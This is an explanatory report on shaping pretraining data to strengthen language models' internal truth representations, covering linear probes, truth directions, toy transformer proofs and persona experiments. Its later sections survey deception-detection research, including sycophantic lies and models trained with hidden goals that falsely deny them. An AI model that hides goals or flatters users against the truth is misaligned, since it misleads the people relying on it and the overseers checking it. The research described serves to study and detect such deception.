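# Designing Pretraining Data to Strengthen a Language Model's Internal Representations of Truth and Honesty

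## Truth directions, honesty and the pretraining mixture

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. During training, it develops internal information about whether a statement is true, although nobody marks its training text as true or false. Designing pretraining data for truth and honesty means choosing, labelling or arranging that text so that this information becomes clearer, applies more widely, or has more influence on what the model asserts. Whether developers can do this on purpose is an open question, which draws on research into both how language models are trained and how they work internally.

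### How a language model learns from text

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

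where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. If a forum post asserts that the Moon landing was staged, the model lowers its loss by predicting the post's words, false as they are. Facts still help, because true statements about the same thing tend to agree with one another across documents. It also helps to work out what sort of writer produced the text. On one account, which *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises, models group the truthful and untruthful writers in their training data into personas, clusters of speakers with shared traits, and then imitate whichever persona fits the text at hand.

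The data mixture determines which kinds of documents the training text contains, and in what proportions, order and format. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the full breakdown of a small mixture of about 60 billion tokens. Filtered web pages supplied 40.2% of the tokens, Reddit 11.9%, news 8.8%, books 8.1% and Wikipedia 6.0%, with most of the rest coming from instruction examples, mathematics and scientific papers. For large models, the mixture changes during training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan in which web pages fall from 69.9% of the first stage, which ran to 6.4 trillion tokens, to 10.5% of the last.

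Many developers now add midtraining, a later and smaller stage of next-token prediction on selected text. The midtraining mixture in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was 90% new data, much of it for coding and science, and 10% pretraining data, kept to preserve what the model had already learned. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, typically through example conversations followed by rewards for good answers. Developers sorted the text in these published mixtures by source and by the skill it should teach, but not by how often it is true.

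### Reading truth from activations

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each activation can depend on all the tokens before it, so the one at the full stop can carry information about the whole sentence.

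A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. For truth, the simplest recipe starts with a set of true and false statements, records the activation for each, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}(x - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

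Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the mean activations of the true and false statements, $\mu$ is the mean activation of all the statements, and $\theta$ is the truth direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. "Paris is in France" gives (2, 3) and "Tokyo is in Japan" gives (0, 1), while the false "Paris is in Japan" gives (0, −1) and "Tokyo is in France" gives (−2, −3). The overall mean is (0, 0), the true mean is (1, 2), and the false mean is (−1, −2), so θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A new statement at (1, 1) scores 2×1 + 4×1 = 6, which σ turns into a probability of 0.998 that it is true. A statement at (−1, 0) scores −2, which gives a probability of 0.12.

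Many researchers instead fit the direction by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. With either method, the usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks the false ones higher, which happens surprisingly often.

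### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

The standard reference on truth directions, though now dated, is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. To choose which activations to probe, they ran a model on a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") and copied single activations into its run on a false one ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"). Some of the activations that moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE were at the statement's last word and full stop, so the probes used activations from there.

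The main test was whether a probe fitted on one topic would transfer to another. In the two larger models, probes that had seen only number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") labelled Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Shared wording does not explain this result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) fitted a classifier to the words alone and got 0.49 on the same transfer, against 0.97 for the published probes. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were merely detecting probable text. A probe they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are the unlikely ones.

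Negation complicated the results. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separates true from false for "The city of X is in Y" pointed the opposite way from the axis for "The city of X is not in Y". The two axes were at right angles deeper in the model and aligned only in later layers. The researchers suggest that the activations mix truth with some other feature, such as how closely two words are associated. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are closely associated.

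The two-number example shows how this works, if the first number stands for truth and the second for association. Negation leaves the link between truth and the first number alone and reverses the link with the second, so true negated statements average (1, −2) and false ones (−1, 2). The old direction θ = (2, 4) now gives the true ones 2 − 8 = −6 and the false ones +6, and the probe is wrong about both. A direction fitted on negated statements would be (2, −4), whose cosine with (2, 4) is (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6. Had association mattered exactly as much as truth, the two directions would have been at right angles, and had it mattered less they would have leaned the same way. Pooling the two sets cancels the association: the means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and θ = (2, 0) gets everything right. Pooling statements with their opposites did improve transfer in the real experiments. Without it the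 probes can fail badly even on close relatives. A probe fitted on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the largest, by the figures in *How High Is 0.6?*

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, which leaves open whether the model does anything with it. Steering tests that: the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and watches the output. Marks and Tegmark added θ while the model judged false translations and measured how far the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved:

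$$\text{effect} = \frac{D^{-}_{\text{steered}} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}},$$

where $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ are the average gaps for true and false statements. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as genuinely true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85, and 0.97 in the reverse experiment that turns true into false. Logistic regression on the same data managed 0.33 and 0.52, although its probes classified about equally well. One result should temper this. The direction from likely and unlikely text, which is not a truth direction at all, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. A large steering effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction stands for truth in particular.

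### How far the probes generalise

Some of the trouble with negation disappears in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trouble also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe for affirmative statements about cities got negated ones almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers the problem had disappeared.

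Other limits seem harder to overcome. On statements that require counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names), a probe trained on the two-city version of the task reached an AUROC of only 0.57, while one that Poulis and colleagues trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82. Just adding "Is the following correct?" before a plain factual statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

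Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a general truth direction exists. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that it does not. They probed for something slightly different, whether a model's own answer is correct, and found that probes transferred among trivia datasets but not to biology or mathematics. Training on six tasks did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and topic-specific directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained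 on all these domains together did well on each.

These findings are more compatible than they appear from the papers' titles. Ying and colleagues showed that one direction can cover every domain in its training set, and Azizian and colleagues showed that such a direction need not cover domains outside that set. Azizian and colleagues' result is probably more important for anyone hoping to monitor a model for unforeseen kinds of falsehood.

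### Truth, deception and honesty

A model can represent that a statement is true, and it can also represent that a speaker is being deceptive, as it might when predicting a liar's lines in a novel. The model itself is honest when what it asserts agrees with what it represents as true. It can therefore be honest but wrong, for example when it repeats a popular misconception it has absorbed. A model with an excellent representation of truth is still dishonest if it represents the right answer and asserts another.

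Researchers often conflate truth and honesty, partly because the data used to train probes does too. A common method places the same factual sentence after "Pretend you are an honest person" and after "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The sentence is equally true in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by truth, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concluded that probes of this kind detect intent rather than content. Marks and Tegmark had already made the distinction explicit in 2023. A model that writes "Paris is in Egypt" because it was instructed to answer incorrectly is following the instruction, but its statement is still false.

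*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) made clearer how much such mix-ups matter. The researchers had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe built on Marks and Tegmark's data scored 0.607, and a version adapted to chat scored 0.885. In a separate test, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, the two versions scored 0.070 and 0.105, so they were tracking obedience far more than truth. To correct this, the researchers added training examples in which following the instructions means giving the wrong answer, and labelled every answer by its factual correctness. The resulting probe scored 0.976 on the character test.

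The same ambiguity can make it look as if a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a model for reporting a secret bit correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the task calls for, so the fitting data could not show which of the two the probe had learned to detect. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The prompt stated the bit, so this second probe may have been reading a stored copy. The experiment also does not show that the model used the information.

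Measuring honesty is harder still, because it requires establishing what the model represents as true in that context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish between being mistaken, knowingly stating a falsehood, and strategic deception, which aims to create a false belief in someone else. They argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this claim so firmly that they interpreted the prompt as changing the model's belief rather than inducing a lie.

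*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals, comparing their false denials of those goals with honest denials of goals they did not have. The probes distinguished the two with a median AUROC of about 0.91. A self-report score, which comes from the model's output rather than its activations, did just as well.

### What it could mean to strengthen a representation

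In the simplest sense, a model's representation of truth is stronger when true and false statements lie further apart and a probe makes fewer errors. But this separation depends on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in fourteen small models, a single axis fell further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts that a model could not produce rose. A mixture with more encyclopedia text could therefore improve separation just by teaching the model more facts, so a fair comparison of two mixtures has to use facts that both resulting models know.

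Generality means that one direction separates true from false statements across topics, sentence forms and situations. A data intervention could easily sharpen this separation for statements about cities but not for sycophantic lies, so the test has to include kinds of falsehood absent from the probe's training data.

Causal use, the closest of the four senses to honesty, means that the representation influences what the model asserts. Generality does not guarantee it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most topic-specific directions slightly widened the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some models the representation of truth has no linear relationship with the output.

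It matters whether a truth direction survives post-training, because people use the assistant rather than the pretrained model. The evidence that it does survive is fairly good, at least for plain facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted a probe on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the finished assistant. On six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted on the assistant, and steering with the pretrained model's direction worked about as well as steering with the assistant's. The direction that governs refusals of harmful requests, by contrast, changed a great deal. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once on Qwen3-32B and found that it still separated true from false statements in 15 finetuned versions, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00.

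Sycophantic lies are the exception: probes for ordinary truths detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama that Ying and colleagues tested, but 0.62 in its chat version. So a truth direction can remain almost unchanged after post-training and still apply to less of the assistant's behavior.

### What developers can change in the data

All these studies probed models that had already been pretrained. They compared model sizes, layers, prompts and later training, but none varied only the pretraining mixture. The direct test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different mixtures, then measure both their truth representations and their honesty. No known study has done this, though the existing evidence on data covers parts of it.

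Four levers recur in that evidence:

- Source labels attach text to each document that says where it comes from, such as its web address, so that the model can learn which sources are reliable.
- Consistency grouping arranges the training text so that statements of the same reliability appear together, which, according to a mathematical model of a small transformer, is enough to produce a truth direction.
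- Changing proportions means raising or lowering the share of false or otherwise unwanted text, and the best share of such text is not obviously zero, since a model may need examples of falsehood to represent the difference.
- Synthetic documents are model-written texts that developers add to make a chosen claim or pattern of behaviour part of what the model learns, and probes can then test whether the model represents an implanted claim as true.

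## A mathematical model of why grouping statements by truth creates a truth direction

Of these four levers, consistency grouping has the most developed theory. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a web page that says the Earth is flat is more likely than most to add that the Moon landing was staged. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better, so the ordinary next-token loss rewards it for keeping track of truth.

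The hypothesis resembles the idea that models learn personas, but it does not require truthful and untruthful writers to sound different. To show that grouping statements by truth can be enough on its own to create a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues used a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) small enough to analyse by hand.

### Sequences of four tokens

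The training text consists of sequences of four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$. Here $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject $x$ has exactly one correct attribute, $g(x)$.

For each sequence, the program that generates the data sets a truth bit $T$ to 1 with probability ρ and to 0 otherwise. If $T = 1$, both attributes are correct. If $T = 0$, the program draws both attributes at random from the whole list. The model is never given $T$.

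In this world, calling an attribute "true" of a subject means only that it is the one that usually follows that subject in the training text. False sequences use the same subjects and attributes as true ones and have no distinctive style, so the only way to work out $T$ is to know the correct attribute of $x$ and compare it with $y$.

### What the truth bit is worth

Suppose a model has memorised all the facts and now has to predict the last token, $y'$. If it ignores the truth bit, its best policy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the $|A|$ possible attributes. Measured in bits, its loss is

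$$-\log_2 \rho \;\text{ on true sequences,} \qquad \log_2 |A| - \log_2(1-\rho) \;\text{ on false ones.}$$

A model that tracks the truth bit can do better. After a correct first pair it predicts $g(x')$ with certainty and has a loss of 0. After an incorrect one it spreads its bets evenly and has a loss of $\log_2 |A|$, which nothing can improve on because the attribute is random. The average saving is therefore

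$$\rho\,(-\log_2 \rho) + (1-\rho)\,(-\log_2(1-\rho)) = H(\rho),$$

the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. This is exact in the limit of a very long list of attributes, and a list of 512 is already long enough: at ρ = 0.99 the saving is 0.0805 bits, against 0.0808 in the limit.

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the sequences are false. It falls to about 0.47 bits at ρ = 0.9, 0.08 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.999. When falsehoods are rare, most of the saving comes from the few false sequences. At ρ = 0.99, tracking the truth bit saves 6.6 bits on each false sequence and only 0.0145 on each true one.

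The calculation so far assumes perfect grouping, in which the two pairs are always both true or both false. With looser grouping, the saving is the amount of information that the first pair's truth gives about the second's. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the second pair shares the first pair's truth bit in only half the sequences, with its bit drawn independently from the same distribution in the rest. The saving drops from 0.47 bits to 0.11. If the second pair's bit is always drawn independently, the saving is zero, however many falsehoods the text contains. So for a developer who wants to encourage a truth direction, the arrangement of false text matters as much as the amount.

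### How cancellation reveals a falsehood

An incentive to track truth does not explain how a network could do it, or why the network would represent truth as a direction that a linear probe can find. The model analysed by hand has one attention layer, which combines information from the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step, which divides a vector by its length.

In this model every token has two coordinates of its own. The input coordinate marks that the token is present, and the output coordinate sets how probable the model makes that token as the next one. Write $e_{\text{France}}$ for a vector with a 1 in the input coordinate for France and 0 everywhere else, and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ for a vector with a 1 in the output coordinate for Paris. Each position in the sequence has a marker too, $p_t$. At position $t$ the model computes

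$$v = e_{\text{current}} + p_t + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} W(e_s + p_s), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $e_s$ marks the token at position $s$ and $W$ is a matrix that the model learns. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained this model with 20 subjects, $W$ took on a regular pattern:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

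with all four coefficients positive. A subject adds a vote for its correct attribute and subtracts its own marker. An attribute does the reverse: it adds the marker of the subject it belongs to and subtracts the vote for itself.

Set all four coefficients to 1. For the true pair France–Paris, France contributes $-e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}}$ and Paris contributes $e_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$. Everything cancels, and the sum has a squared length of 0. For the false pair France–Rome, the second contribution is $e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$, so the sum is

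$$-e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}} + e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}.$$

Nothing cancels here, and the squared length is 4.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a direction. At the attribute's position, the vector $v$ also contains the current token's marker and the position marker, each of length 1, while averaging over two tokens halves the sum above. Leaving aside the position terms inside $W$, which cancel in the simplest case, the squared length of $v$ is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases before normalisation. Afterwards it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false pair, whatever the subject. A probe that reads this one coordinate and sets its threshold at 0.64 makes no mistakes. (The published proof omits the factor of ¼ that comes from squaring the half, and so gives squared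 lengths of 2 and 6. The separation still exists, but with these coefficients its margin is 0.065 rather than the stated 0.149.)

Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones, whatever the coefficients. Swapping the attributes of the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome gives the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, which contain the same four tokens. Before normalisation, each pair's vector is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so the two true vectors and the two false vectors have the same total. A linear probe's scores for the two sets must therefore also have equal totals, so it cannot score both true pairs above the threshold and both false pairs below it.

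The same circuit changes what the model predicts. If the third token is "Churchill's nationality" and the coefficients stay at 1, the output coordinate for "British" after France–Paris is 0.27 and all the others are 0. After France–Rome, "British" and "Paris" tie at 0.24. The value for "British" is lower because the vector was longer before normalisation, and "Paris" ties with it because nothing cancelled the contribution from "France". The model is therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one, as the entropy argument requires. Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that, with any positive coefficients, the correct answer leads after a true pair but not after a false one.

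They also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces this pattern in three large steps in a version of the model without position markers. The first step links each subject to its attribute. The second strengthens the link and begins to subtract the subject's own marker, and the third fills in the contributions of the attributes. The subtraction helps because normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so the model can raise the correct answer's coordinate by shrinking everything else, including the markers of tokens it has already used.

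### Facts first, truth later

The proofs keep the attention pattern and token vectors fixed. To see what happens without those restrictions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model on sequences with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. They repeated the run five times from different random starting points. Throughout training, they fitted linear probes to distinguish true from false sequences, using equal numbers of each.

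The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 on both true and false sequences, which resulted in a high loss on the false ones. The truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, of which about 10,000 were false. Around the same time, the probability of the correct attribute on false sequences fell. This order makes sense because a model cannot distinguish a wrong attribute from the right one until it has learned the right one.

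The trained model also seems to use roughly the mechanism from the proofs. The vectors for a subject and its correct attribute point in nearly opposite directions along their main axis, so their average is close to zero. A probe on the activations before normalisation did no better than always guessing the more common answer, but after normalisation it separated true from false. The details varied with the settings, and in some runs the learned matrix did not closely resemble the idealised one. In four of five runs with three layers, the model detected the mismatch at the first attribute and then copied the result forward to the second subject.

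A stronger representation of truth can make a pretrained model better at imitating unreliable text. Early in training, before it had a truth direction, the model gave the right answer in every context. Once it had one, it used its truth bit to predict the text, so after a falsehood it gave the correct answer a lower probability and stopped answering correctly there. Developers would still need some other way, such as post-training, to make the model assert what it represents as true.

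### A corpus without falsehoods

Ravfogel and colleagues then varied ρ, the share of training sequences that were true. The truth direction took longer to appear as ρ rose, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It never appeared at ρ = 1, when all the training sequences were true.

The hand-analysed model, by contrast, separated true from false even at ρ = 1, although its training data contained no false sequences. Its attention is fixed, so it has to average over all the earlier tokens, and the cancelling terms arise as a by-product of memorising facts under normalisation. When training can also change the attention, the model learns to attend only to the second subject, because nothing before it helps to predict the second attribute. Information about the first pair then never reaches the position where the model predicts the second attribute.

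The model with trainable attention is closer to a real language model than the other one is, so its result should probably carry more weight. The result implies that filtering every false statement out of a corpus would remove the training pressure that forms a truth direction through this mechanism, which is one argument for deliberately adding unwanted text.

This result supports only limited conclusions about real pretraining data. One false sequence in a thousand was enough to produce a truth direction, given sufficient training, and no filter for web text comes close to removing every falsehood. The share of falsehoods mainly affected how soon the direction appeared. False text also does little harm in this setup because the errors are random. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute follows its subject about 513 times as often as any particular wrong one, so the model can still learn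 the facts easily. Real misconceptions, however, are repeated, and a model that reads one often enough may learn it as a fact.

The runs at different values of ρ are a small-scale version of the probing half of the direct test. But the models have a vocabulary of about a thousand tokens and no assistant stage, so no one could measure their honesty.

### From symbols to sentences

To get closer to real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about things like where people were born or which languages they speak. They made false versions by replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as "Rome" for "Paris", and joined statements into pairs that were both true or both false, with ρ = 0.99. They then trained small transformers on these pairs. Unlike the earlier models, these had feed-forward layers, and most were two to nine layers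 deep.

The models followed the same sequence. They memorised the facts quickly and separated true from false later, while becoming less certain on false pairs. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was nearly perfect. The runs differed most in how fast the probability of the correct answer fell on false pairs. Each model saw only one type of fact, such as where people work, so these runs show that grouping works on English sentences, but not whether the resulting direction would carry over to another topic.

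They also looked for signs of the hypothesis in Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. They had it complete 128 statements about which language someone speaks, after either two true sentences or two false ones. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after the false sentences. The hypothesis predicts this, but it is not very specific evidence. A model that continues whatever pattern is in its prompt would also give more wrong answers after wrong answers, whether or not falsehoods had clustered in its training text.

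Ravfogel and colleagues used steering to test whether the truth direction contributes to this drop. A linear probe could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When the researchers added three times the difference-in-means direction to the model's activations at layer 11, the correct answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction affects the model's answers, but they did not report steering with a comparison direction, such as the one for likely text that had large effects in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

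The most informative check used Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, which published copies saved at many points during pretraining. In each test, the model completed the last of several factual statements after either true or false ones. The table gives the share of final statements completed correctly, how much higher the model's entropy (its uncertainty) was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe could classify the earlier statements as true or false from the model's activations.

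| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

All three numbers rise together for most of training, without the clear gap between memorising and separating that the small models had. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model, so different facts are at different stages at any given time. That is plausible, but the table alone fits almost any account in which a model improves at everything during training. They also found no evidence in Pythia that normalisation creates the separation, and the truth signal built up gradually across many layers. Large models may therefore not use the cancellation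 circuit, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as only one possible mechanism. The entropy argument is stronger because it depends on the data and not on how a network is built.

Large models can also reverse which answers they represent as factual, which the small ones cannot do. In the toy world the facts are fixed, and a falsehood only makes the model rely on them less. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction on basic questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included examples where the prompt told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not just track what the model was about to output. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant came to claim that it was conscious or a god. On questions related to the conversation, the representation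 reversed, with false answers now on the factual side, but it stayed roughly the same for unrelated science questions. A single truth bit for the whole context would not produce this pattern, which looks more like the model taking on a particular character's view of particular topics. Steering along such a direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation, so the Llama result, which comes from prompts a few sentences long, may not hold in longer ones.

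### What the four-token world leaves out

The synthetic data contain only one type of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues note that with several types, the same subject would have a different answer for each, and the model would have to use the context to retrieve the right one. Ying and colleagues found that general and topic-specific truth directions coexist. The entropy argument may explain why, though nobody has tested this. A general truth bit lowers the loss only if falsehood on one topic predicts falsehood on another. If writers are reliable about medicine but unreliable about politics, a separate bit for each topic predicts the text better. If this explanation is right, a developer who wants a general direction should mix topics within each group of true or false statements.

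The mathematical model also simplifies by assuming that errors are random. People who get Australia's capital wrong usually say Sydney, and someone who believes one conspiracy theory tends to believe others that fit with it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false versions of real facts have their own patterns, and that facts constrain one another. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. When errors are consistent with one another, a language model can learn them as a rival set of facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines this possibility.

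Finally, the entropy argument for why a model tracks truth also applies to any other property that neighbouring sentences tend to share. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) draws on the same hypothesis when discussing why models separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The four-token sequences were designed so that truth was the only property the two halves shared. Real text sorted by reliability will also be sorted by style, topic and spelling quality, all of which are easier to detect than truth. A developer who groups documents this way might therefore strengthen a direction for encyclopedic prose instead. To check, they would need to probe the model with true and false statements written in the same style.

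### Do false statements really cluster?

The argument depends on the claim that falsehoods cluster in natural text. To support this claim, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators marked whether each event is a fact. They kept the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, which they called "certain-true" or "certain-false", and 2.09% of these were certain-false. If the certain-false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same document were both certain-false would be 0.00044, but it was actually 0.0009, about twice as high.

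But *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the label for an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen, whereas this argument needs a label for false statements. In one of the paper's examples, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the label because it did not happen, yet the sentence about it may be true. The annotators judged from the text alone, so a false statement can also be labeled certain-true. For example, if an article stated as fact that NASA staged the Moon landing, "staged" would get that label.

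Ravfogel and colleagues therefore found that reports of things not happening tend to cluster. This can happen for ordinary reasons, as when an article about a cancelled tour mentions several concerts that never took place. The annotation rules may have added to the clustering, because when an event did not happen, one rule has annotators give the same label to events marked in the documents as its preconditions. The choice of documents makes the dataset even less suitable for studying falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts.

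Even at face value, the clustering is slight. If the certain-false mentions were perfectly grouped, knowing the status of one mention would reduce uncertainty about the status of another by 0.146 bits. With the measured clustering, the reduction is about 0.0003 bits, roughly 500 times less. A model can combine evidence from many statements in a document (these documents have about 24 labelled mentions each), so the real incentive would be greater than this comparison suggests, but still far weaker than in the four-token world.

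The co-occurrence hypothesis is still plausible, since falsehoods visibly cluster on conspiracy websites, but no one has measured it directly yet. Researchers could do so by fact-checking pairs of claims from a pretraining corpus, some from the same document and some from different ones, and comparing how often both claims are false. If falsehoods already cluster strongly, models get most of the benefit of consistency grouping from ordinary text, and developers have less to gain by grouping documents themselves.

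## Small models trained from scratch: reliable speakers and consistent errors

The four-token corpus has no speakers, and its errors are random. Two sets of experiments on small models add named speakers and consistent errors. Their results complicate the case for grouping text by reliability.

### The persona hypothesis

No source is right about everything, so a model cannot learn a general notion of truth by copying one reliable writer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that it learns from what reliable writers have in common. On their account, every piece of text comes from an agent, such as the BBC or a particular forum user, with its own beliefs and style. Agents who tend to be truthful resemble one another, perhaps because they write formally or agree on certain facts, and this cluster of similar agents is a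 truthful persona. In symbols, the text arises in two steps:

$$\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid \theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the persona, $\theta$ the agent and $x$ the text.

The persona hypothesis holds that a model infers the persona behind a text, represents that persona in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. It also holds that the model can do this only if the truthful agents in its training data share features. If both claims are right, a model that has seen an unfamiliar outlet get vaccines and the Moon landing right will predict that the outlet is right about the climate too.

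The second part is a claim about training data. It is hard to test on a model that someone else pretrained, so Joshi and colleagues built their own corpus.

### Arithmetic with named speakers

Each line of the corpus gives an agent's name and then an equation, such as "A | 12 op 34 = 10". Every operator has two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For one operator, the true meaning adds the last digit of $x$ to the last digit of $2y$, while the false meaning adds the first digit of $2x$ to the last digit of $y$. So 12 op 34 is 2 + 8 = 10 under the true meaning and 2 + 4 = 6 under the false one. A reliable agent uses an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an unreliable agent uses it at most 20% of the time.

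The researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on two versions of this corpus. In the version with a truthful persona, agents A and B were reliable on every operator, and C and D were unreliable on every operator. In the version without one, each agent was reliable on its own separate set of operators. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the activation at the equals sign to predict whether the model was about to give the true answer. They trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half. It scored higher when the corpus contained a truthful persona, whether there were 8 operators or 20, and its scores varied much more between runs without the persona.

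This comparison is weaker than it looks. When A and B are always reliable, their names almost completely predict whether the next answer will be true, so a probe that merely detects "A or B" would pass the test without any representation of truth. In the scattered corpus, names don't help predict whether answers on new operators are true, so the same probe would fail. The scattered corpus also has a smaller share of true equations, at most about 30% against about 50% in the other corpus, because no two agents are reliable on the same operator.

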